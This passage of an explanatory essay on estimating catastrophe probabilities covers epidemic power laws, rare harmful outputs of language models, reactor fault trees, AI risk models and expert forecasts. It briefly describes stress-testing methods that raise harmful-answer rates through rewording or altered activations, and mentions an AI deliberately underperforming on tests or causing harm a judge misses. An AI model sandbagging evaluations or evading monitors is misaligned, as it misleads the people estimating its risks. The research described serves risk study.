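The power-law fit also changes with the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 33,100 to 364,000 deaths leaves 21 epidemics, increases α to about 0.45 and lowers the chance of a billion deaths to 0.8 percent. At the highest cut-offs α exceeds 1, which would make the mean finite. Corral shows that log-normal data produce this kind of drift. When he simulated lists of 72 epidemics from the log-normal, the largest epidemic's share of all deaths also stayed well above zero, so the check Cirillo and Taleb relied on cannot distinguish the two curves.

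In a formal test, a power law fit the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but a log-normal fit significantly better when smaller ones were included. This does not settle the shape of the tail, because simulated log-normal data also resemble a power law if one looks only at the largest events. Corral thinks several other curves might fit just as well.

The log-normal is not reassuring either. Corral estimated the expected final death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The average for the 18 such epidemics on the list is 21 million deaths, while the log-normal gives 109 million and the power law gives an infinite toll. He seems right that the data do not establish a power law, but the warning against planning for an average epidemic holds under either curve.

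### How much depends on the cap

Corral (2024) later examined the shadow mean in *Moments of undersampled distributions*. He kept α at 0.62 and the threshold at 200,000 deaths, and tried different ways of capping the death toll at the world's population. The average ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million deaths. Some of the lower figures are hard to reconcile with a plain average of 14 million, but more moderate choices also give different results. Cutting the power law off sharply at 8 billion gives 18.3 million, while the Cirillo–Taleb formula gives 26.5 million in his simulation.

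The sharp cut-off gives the smaller number, which is odd because Cirillo and Taleb meant their formula to produce a smoother cut-off. Their formula gives a larger number because it moves the probability of impossible death tolls to just below the total population. This affects only about 0.14 percent of epidemics above the threshold, but if each of them killed all 8 billion people, they would add about 11 million deaths to the average. Corral sees no physical reason to think that epidemics which kill almost everyone are that likely.

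Most of these models differ only above a billion deaths. Corral calculates that a list of 72 epidemics has about a 1 percent chance of including one that large. His figure assumes that the power law holds down to 1,000 deaths, which makes giant epidemics rarer than Cirillo and Taleb's fit does. With their fit the chance is about 25 percent, so even then the list would probably contain no epidemic large enough to help us choose between the models. Corral concludes that calculating the average is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk.

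### Missing epidemics and mixed causes

These chances apply to each listed epidemic, so a yearly risk also requires the number of epidemics per year. The list has about 0.1 a year from 1485 to 2000 and about 0.5 a year since. Multiplying these rates by the two chances in the table gives estimates ranging from a billion-death epidemic about every 120 years to one about every 3,900 years. The rate since 2000 is probably misleading because modern health agencies notice small outbreaks that medieval chroniclers would have missed.

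Corral found only one epidemic on the list between 737 and 1485, the Black Death. He also found ten epidemics in Spain alone that killed more than 10,000 people each and are missing from it. If small epidemics are more likely to be missing than large ones, the list exaggerates the share that become enormous. Cirillo and Taleb's test of dropping epidemics at random cannot correct this, because it does not add the missing ones.

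Even a complete list would mix outbreaks produced by different processes. Medieval towns had no vaccines or antibiotics, but they also had no air travel. How a disease spreads also depends on its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. If the number is below 1, outbreaks die out, and very large ones are extremely rare. If it is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by luck or grows until something stops it. In a simple model where it is exactly 1, outbreak sizes follow a power law with an α of 0.5.

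This gives Corral a theoretical reason to expect a power law after all. If people respond to a growing epidemic by avoiding contact, they may push the number down toward 1 and hold it there. He stresses how idealized this is, since the result depends on which diseases emerge and how well people respond. The argument also has little bearing on an engineered pathogen, which someone might design to defeat that response.

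Even a large dataset of smaller disasters can give an unreliable estimate for the largest ones, as terrorism shows. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a power law that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and extended it to the whole human population. This gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the observed pattern covers about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the calculation extends it by another seven. A slight downward bend in the power-law line would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller. The line's slope also varied a lot during the 50 years, and future technology could change it again in either direction.

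### Epidemics measured by their speed

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) avoided some of these difficulties in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* by using a larger dataset and a different measure of size. They gathered records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls and durations. For those 182, they calculated intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The third plague pandemic killed 18.5 million people over about a century, so it was far less intense than the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 32 million in about two years. Intensity has no fixed maximum, so the calculation does not need a cap at the world's population.

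A generalized Pareto distribution fitted the intensities well, with a ξ of 1.40 and therefore an α of 0.71. The researchers assumed this distribution stayed the same over the centuries but let the number of epidemics per year vary, as it does in the record. If P is the chance that a single epidemic stays below some intensity, the chance that all n epidemics in a year stay below it is P^n. They averaged these yearly probabilities over 20-year periods to get the yearly risk at different times in history.

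By this estimate, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years, with a 95 percent interval of 332 to 489 years. Around 1918, when new epidemics were more frequent, the estimate is once in 91 years. A conventional method that assumes a constant rate gives once in 235 years for every period. If environmental change triples the rate at which new diseases emerge, which the researchers consider consistent with recent trends, such an epidemic would occur once in 127 years.

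Marani and colleagues produced the range of 332 to 489 years by varying each historical intensity at random by up to 50 percent. The range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the 72 epidemics. It accounts for possible errors in the old figures, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or no longer applies. The researchers also excluded epidemics that ended because of vaccines or effective treatments, along with all epidemics after 1945. Their estimate for today therefore combines the recent number of epidemics with intensities from a time when there were few vaccines or effective treatments.

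In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve much further and estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity can now be expected more often than once every 12,000 years. They assumed that a vaccine or treatment would take a year to arrive. To kill half the world's population in a year, a pandemic would have to be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in their data. The 400-year figure deserves much more confidence than the 12,000-year one because it stays within the range of the record.

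### Rare answers from language models

AI has no comparable list of past disasters. titotal points out that too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about. In 2026, several research groups instead studied rare outputs of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Researchers can give a model the same request thousands of times, but they cannot rerun the last 80 years to see how often nuclear war breaks out.

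The answers vary because a model generates its words partly at random. It may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behavior too rare to appear in testing can become prominent once a model is in wide use. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average.

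Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five fairly small language models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Sampling on that scale takes a lot of computation, and smaller samples usually miss rare answers. If a harmful answer has a chance of 1 in 10,000, there is a 95 percent chance that 500 samples will contain none, and the rule of three would give only an upper bound of 0.6 percent. Angell and colleagues used a technique called importance sampling to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this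 altered version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. A harmful answer that the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of an answer.

Other techniques approach the rare event in stages. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but keep shifting effort toward the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by multiplying the chances of passing successive levels on the way to the event. For example, if there are nine levels and the chance of passing each is 1 in 10, the event has a 1 in a billion chance.

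These are real measurements, and researchers can check them by brute force for the less rare outputs, but each one applies to a particular request. When Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million. One rewording with much the same meaning raised it to 19 percent. The risk in use therefore depends on what people ask and how they phrase it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also focuses on a fixed input, but notes that the risk in deployment may be an average over many inputs.

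Researchers have also used extreme value theory to forecast the worst request that a model will meet. Angell and colleagues made 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, estimated the risk for 30 percent of the rewordings, and used the results to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, whereas no one can show that a forecast of a billion-death epidemic is accurate. The test was fairly easy, though, because rewordings of the same request could fall into both groups. A forecast from a few tasks may also understate the worst case in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training the model itself to make such forecasts more accurate.

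In the experiments on dangerous requests, an answer counted as "harmful" if another AI model gave it a high enough score. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge misses. Sampling can also find only the kinds of harm that the judge has instructions to look for. They tested single exchanges with models that do not reason step by step, whereas many newer systems carry out long tasks with access to software and the internet.

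Several other things must also happen before a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe. Suppose testers find that a model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. For a pandemic to follow, someone would have to ask for the instructions, get past any other safeguards, make the pathogen and release it, and the disease would then have to spread. Sampling the model's answers estimates only how often it gives the instructions, not the probability of the other steps.

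## Can the probability be calculated from the parts of an accident?

The steps from a dangerous answer to a pandemic resemble those of an industrial accident, and engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of such accidents. Analysts estimate how often each part fails and combine the results into a probability for the whole accident. They can do this even if the accident has never happened, because pumps, valves and switches fail often enough for there to be records of their failures.

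### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe in a nuclear reactor bursts once in 1,000 years on average. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the emergency cooling works, the accident ends. If it doesn't, the fuel overheats and the core melts. The containment building around the reactor may then hold the radioactivity in, or fail and let it out.

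A fault tree runs in the other direction, from a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In this reactor, the emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if the signal that starts them fails. Where all the causes have to occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of them is enough, the analyst multiplies the chances that each does not occur and subtracts the result from 1. If each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the signal fails 1 time in 10,000, the calculation goes as follows:

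- Both pumps fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- Emergency cooling fails: 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0002
- The core melts in a given year: 0.001 × 0.0002 = 0.0000002, or 1 in 5 million

If the containment fails in one melt out of ten, the chance of a release is 1 in 50 million a year. That rate is too low to observe, but a few hundred pumps are enough to measure how often pumps fail to start.

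The multiplication is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood in the pump room or a mistake the same mechanic made twice. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, but both now fail about 1 time in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000, and a core melt becomes six times as likely. A third pump of the same kind would hardly help, because the flood would disable it too.

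A big enough shared cause can produce all the failures in the tree at once. If an earthquake strong enough to break the pipe and wreck both pumps strikes once in 10,000 years, a core melt is about 500 times as likely as in the original calculation. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, the tsunami flooded its backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, note that reactor assessments include estimates for shared causes. But the assessments usually treat each reactor as a single unit in an ideal environment, so they neglect events that hit several reactors and their surroundings together.

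### The reactor record

In 1957, there was very little operating experience with nuclear power. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about an accident that could kill 3,400 people, and used their answers to estimate its probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

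The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with fault trees and event trees. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed a team of 60 people, who worked on it for three years. American reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The team calculated a rate of about 1 in 20,000, which is about 300 times lower. They put the chance that a person living near a reactor would die in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year.

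Sornette and colleagues count three accidents with core damage in the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years that the world's power plants had accumulated by about 2011: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, one would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, so the estimate was too low, though how far too low depends on how one counts.

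| Way of counting | Core-damage accidents | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 4% |
| Fukushima as three accidents | 5 | 0.1% |
| Raju's wider count | 8 | about 1 in 800,000 |

The middle row overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats accidents as independent but a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The last row uses the list in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016). The paper concludes that the record rules out the industry's calculations at a very high confidence level, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions. Raju adds that the industry's behavior in debates over who should pay for accidents suggests that it doesn't trust the calculations either.

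Even the number of past accidents is hard to establish. Rose and Sweeting (2016) had to use lists compiled by a newspaper and by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents. They estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and find little or no sign that operators have learned from past accidents. At that rate, the world's roughly 440 reactors would average more than one melt per decade, but a given decade would still have a 30 percent chance of having none.

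*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that component models underestimate the risk. But the 1975 figure has a reasonable defense. The 1975 study covered American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a different type. Three Mile Island is the only core melt among the plants the study described. About a hundred of those plants have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years in total, and the 1975 estimate gives a nearly 20 percent chance of at least one core melt in that time. The team also attached a factor-of-five uncertainty to the accident probabilities in its risk charts. If the same margin applies to core melts, the rate could be as high as 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, which would give three or four core melts in 15,000 reactor-years.

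Part of the trouble was how the study presented its results. In a later history, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that limited data made the calculations uncertain, and that the summary hid this uncertainty by presenting the low probabilities with assurance. Critics objected so strongly that the commission set up an outside review in 1977, which found the margins of error "greatly understated". *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, disputed this finding. It compared the study with the experience of commercial and naval reactors and concluded that the study's estimate of the core-melt probability could not be too low. That conclusion now looks too confident, since the reactors that melted down at Fukushima were of a type the study had covered.

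Estimates for large releases of radioactivity fit the record less well. Sornette and colleagues take 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year as the most cautious of the usual figures. That rate implies 0.1 to 0.15 large releases over the same history, but there were at least two. They rightly warn that so few events cannot support broad conclusions.

More data comes from 99 nuclear events of varying size on Sovacool's list, each of which killed someone or cost more than $50,000. The losses followed a power law with an α of about 0.7. Component models predicted a much thinner tail, and their frequencies for events costing over $1 billion were about 100 times too low. The comparison is rough, because the list mixes several kinds of nuclear facility and the models describe power reactors. After Chernobyl, the number of events per year fell by about 70 percent, but the share that became very expensive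 did not change noticeably. Operators seem to have improved more at preventing accidents than at keeping them from getting worse.

Sornette and colleagues suggest that cascades produce the fat tail. If each stage of an accident has a 1 in 5 chance of leading to another that does ten times as much damage, then accidents ten times as damaging are a fifth as frequent, which gives an α of 0.7. A fault tree will understate the tail if it omits some of the routes from one stage to the next.

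The trees are still useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, which is mainly how specialists use them. A tree can correctly show that one valve matters more than another even if its total probability is ten times too low. But the total does matter for judging whether a catastrophe is likely enough to worry about.

### The space shuttle

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they thought such a loss was. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100.

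Shuttles had flown 135 times by the program's end in 2011, and NASA lost two of them, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was 39 percent. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was about one in a million. The engineers already knew about Challenger when they gave Feynman their estimates, so the 110 flights after it are a fairer test. One loss in 110 flights is still more than 300 times as probable at the engineers' figure as at the managers'.

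The same record cannot support finer distinctions, such as between a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in 50. The chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights is 24 percent at the first risk and 25 percent at the second. The record is also more a test of people's judgment than of component models, since the managers' figure was a target.

An average over all flights also doesn't reflect the conditions on a particular day. Challenger was lost because cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Each joint had a backup O-ring, but the cold affected both, just as a flood disables both pumps in the example above. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, but their managers overruled them. Even an estimate of 1 in 100 was probably much too low for that flight.

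### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Rasmussen's team could look up how often valves fail, but not how often a safety analysis leaves out something important. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities, this second kind of failure matters more. A calculated probability is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then the probability we actually want is

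P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and that one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw. We also need the chance of catastrophe if this report is flawed, and Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for that too. The result is

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

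or just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest explanation would be a mistake in the report, not terrible luck.

The correction matters only when the stated risk is tiny, since an extra chance of one in a million hardly changes a risk of 10 percent. Correcting a mistake could lower an estimate of one in a billion by at most one in a billion, but could raise it by far more. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and we should use the report's figure, the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

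They accept that people can get some small probabilities right, since otherwise nobody could run a lottery. But a lottery has a simple mechanism and sells millions of tickets, so mistakes in calculating its odds come to light.

### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time, and calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent, more than a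 million times the calculated risk.

The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the calculation ignored the possible bias in what survivors see. Their own bound was lower, at one in a trillion per year. (If Thomas is right about survivors, the correction may not even have been necessary.)

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a different worry, that it might create a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the case for its safety changed:

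- In 1999, physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001, two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider could.
- In 2003, a report from CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, concluded that any black holes would evaporate at once through a process called Hawking radiation, which nobody had confirmed by experiment.
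- In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether they would.
- In 2008, a new paper offered an argument that did not rely on evaporation alone.

The 2008 paper argued that black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays create would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, with no ill effect. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues approve of this structure because each argument still applies if the one before it fails.

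They still thought the safety report did not settle the question. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw still had to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low.

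The arithmetic is right, but the threshold of 0.15 percent seems easier to meet than they suggest. The 1999 assurance was mistaken, but this removed only one reason for confidence, and others remained. However, the people judging those other reasons were not independent. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and that one of them co-wrote the 2008 paper.

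### Estimating the flaw itself

To find the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate | theory is adequate) × P(calculations are correct).

Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory didn't account for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

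Some error rates are available. Journals retract about 1 in 16,000 biomedical papers. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors.

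These rates are a guide only if collider safety reports belong in the same reference class as drug charts, which is doubtful. They also overstate the chance of an important flaw, because most of the errors are too small to matter. A rounding mistake, for example, doesn't turn one in a billion into one in a thousand. Retraction rates understate that chance, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. For a long, novel argument, a chance somewhere above 1 in 1,000 seems reasonable, although this figure is a judgment.

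Extra checking lowers the figure by less than it would if reviews were independent, because reviewers who share the same training and assumptions tend to miss the same things. In 2007, a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider blew apart during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the flaw. If each review had independently had a 1 in 10 chance of missing it, all four would have done so only 1 time in 10,000. Ord and colleagues recommend that other teams repeat the work with different theories and models, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

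The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is even harder to estimate, though the accident record can provide an estimate for reactors. Regulators have accepted a calculated core-damage rate of 2 in a million per year for a new Finnish reactor. If there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is badly flawed, and a badly analyzed reactor melts down as often as Rose and Sweeting's historical average, the combined rate is about 29 in a million per year. That is about 14 times the calculated rate but still well below the historical average, so the calculation still lowers the estimated risk.

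An unprecedented catastrophe has no historical average. If the argument fails, the catastrophe's probability is roughly what it was before anyone made the argument, which is the number the component model was supposed to provide. In the example of the one-in-a-billion report, the overall risk is 1 in 10,000 if we put this probability at 1 in 10, and 2 in a billion if we put it at one in a million. The formula can show that a tiny calculated risk is not established, but not how much larger the real risk is.

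### Component models of AI risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues adapted these techniques to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025). They have applied their method mainly to cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use large language models, and they hope it will also work for biological weapons and loss of control.

The modelers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only the most plausible and important. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They derive the chance of success from a tree of steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code.

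Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make five attempts a year, that each attempt must pass three steps with chances of 50, 40 and 25 percent, and that each success causes $2 million in damage. One attempt in 20 then succeeds, and the expected damage is $50 million a year. If an AI system makes each step 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the expected damage rises to about $169 million a year, even with no new attackers or extra attempts.

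There is little data on how much AI helps with each step, so the modelers ask experts. They show each expert a task from a standard test of AI ability and ask how likely an attacker is to complete a step with help from a system that can do tasks up to that difficulty. The expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and says how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.

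Murray and colleagues fit a probability curve to each of these three-point estimates and combine the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer draws one value at random from each of a single expert's curves and calculates the total damage. A pessimist's estimates are therefore combined only with each other. Many runs produce a range of possible totals. This range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the numbers, but not the possibility that the tree is missing a branch.

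Building one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and computer security, and Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models to simulate the experts. In one check of a human expert, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist for review, and the specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one person, and noticing an altered number is easier than knowing the right one, so how accurate such experts are is a separate question.

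Murray and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. They use a value of zero for the "leak" term, which covers routes to harm that nobody has listed. They don't model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. They also assume that tests of an AI system measure what it can do. If a system deliberately underperformed on tests, every estimate in every scenario would be too low, and they expect that this shared cause would outweigh everything else in the model.

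They think tail risks need separate modeling, because their three-point estimates cover only the uncertainty about the average outcome. For example, a type of attack might cost $1 million in all but one case in 10,000, when it spreads and costs $10 billion. The rare case doubles the average, but an expert thinking about typical attacks may leave it out, and simulations based on that expert's estimate will then omit it too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* similarly warns that modelers short of time may underestimate catastrophic outcomes. So the most developed method of this kind does not yet estimate the part of the risk that would matter most.

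The workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026 left several basic problems open. Participants did not agree on whether fault trees, event trees or some other structure suits AI best. Most current models treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling the links between inputs is laborious, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defense, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

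Any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so many of the resulting estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help someone decide which defense to pay for first, but showing that a system is safe enough to release requires an upper bound.

The hardest problem is validation. Reactor models can be checked against past accidents, though there have been few, whereas the catastrophes in these AI models have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing single steps, for example by giving novice hackers an AI system and comparing their success with the model's prediction. They also suggest checking whether small changes in the inputs greatly change the final estimate, and whether several models rank the same precautions in the same order. Experiments on single steps could expose a bad input. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models that rely on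 the same experts and list of scenarios can all be wrong at once.

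## Can expert forecasts supply the missing probability?

A component model relies on expert judgment for every step that nobody has measured. Researchers can also skip the model and ask people how likely the whole catastrophe is. Their estimates can reflect everything they know, including things that no fault tree covers. Researchers can always get an estimate this way, but checking its accuracy is much harder.

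Expert elicitation is any structured method of getting such numbers from experts. The simplest form is a survey. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In a forecasting tournament, participants forecast whether many events will happen by set dates, and the organizers score the forecasts against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasting for 20 years, used such scores to identify "superforecasters", people who are unusually accurate on questions about politics and world events.

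### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about the year 2100. Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted the others' forecasts.

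The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Specialists put the chance of it causing extinction at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent.

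Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed and no result would soon embarrass them. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

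Some participants blamed the format, which had them argue in written comment threads with teammates they mostly knew only by username. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime.

The specialists were also an unusual sample, so their median is a poor guide to what specialists in general believe. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has a long-standing interest in extinction risks, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did.

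The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. It reported that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, about 170 times the skeptical group's estimate of 0.12 percent.

How researchers ask the question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in a million") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected the tournament's participants to be less susceptible, which is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect would be large compared with the gap between the two groups. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, also from the institute, notes that people usually treat a tiny probability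 as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it.

### The figures for 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The paper of the same name (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 people from industry, universities and policy. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths.

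The median expert gave this a 0.3 percent chance by 2030 and a 2 percent chance by 2050. The survey also asked for forecasts assuming that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant (the slow case) or that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks (the rapid case). The table shows these answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, alongside those the institute collected from language models in September.

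| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The conditional forecasts are useful because, although nobody can check the 5 percent, it will be clear within a few years whether progress was rapid. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a similar exercise with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

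A different definition of catastrophe gives very different numbers. *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk up to 2030. For 18 of these, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. The study counted any financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these estimates may be consistent with the panel's 0.3 percent.

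The language-model forecasts come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the method. The dashboard shows the median forecast of the four models that score highest on an index of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, the four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The process runs weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

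Models don't get tired, so they can answer far more questions than people will. In one comparison, forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rise by a factor of 1.42 when AI is assumed to advance faster than expected over the next six months.

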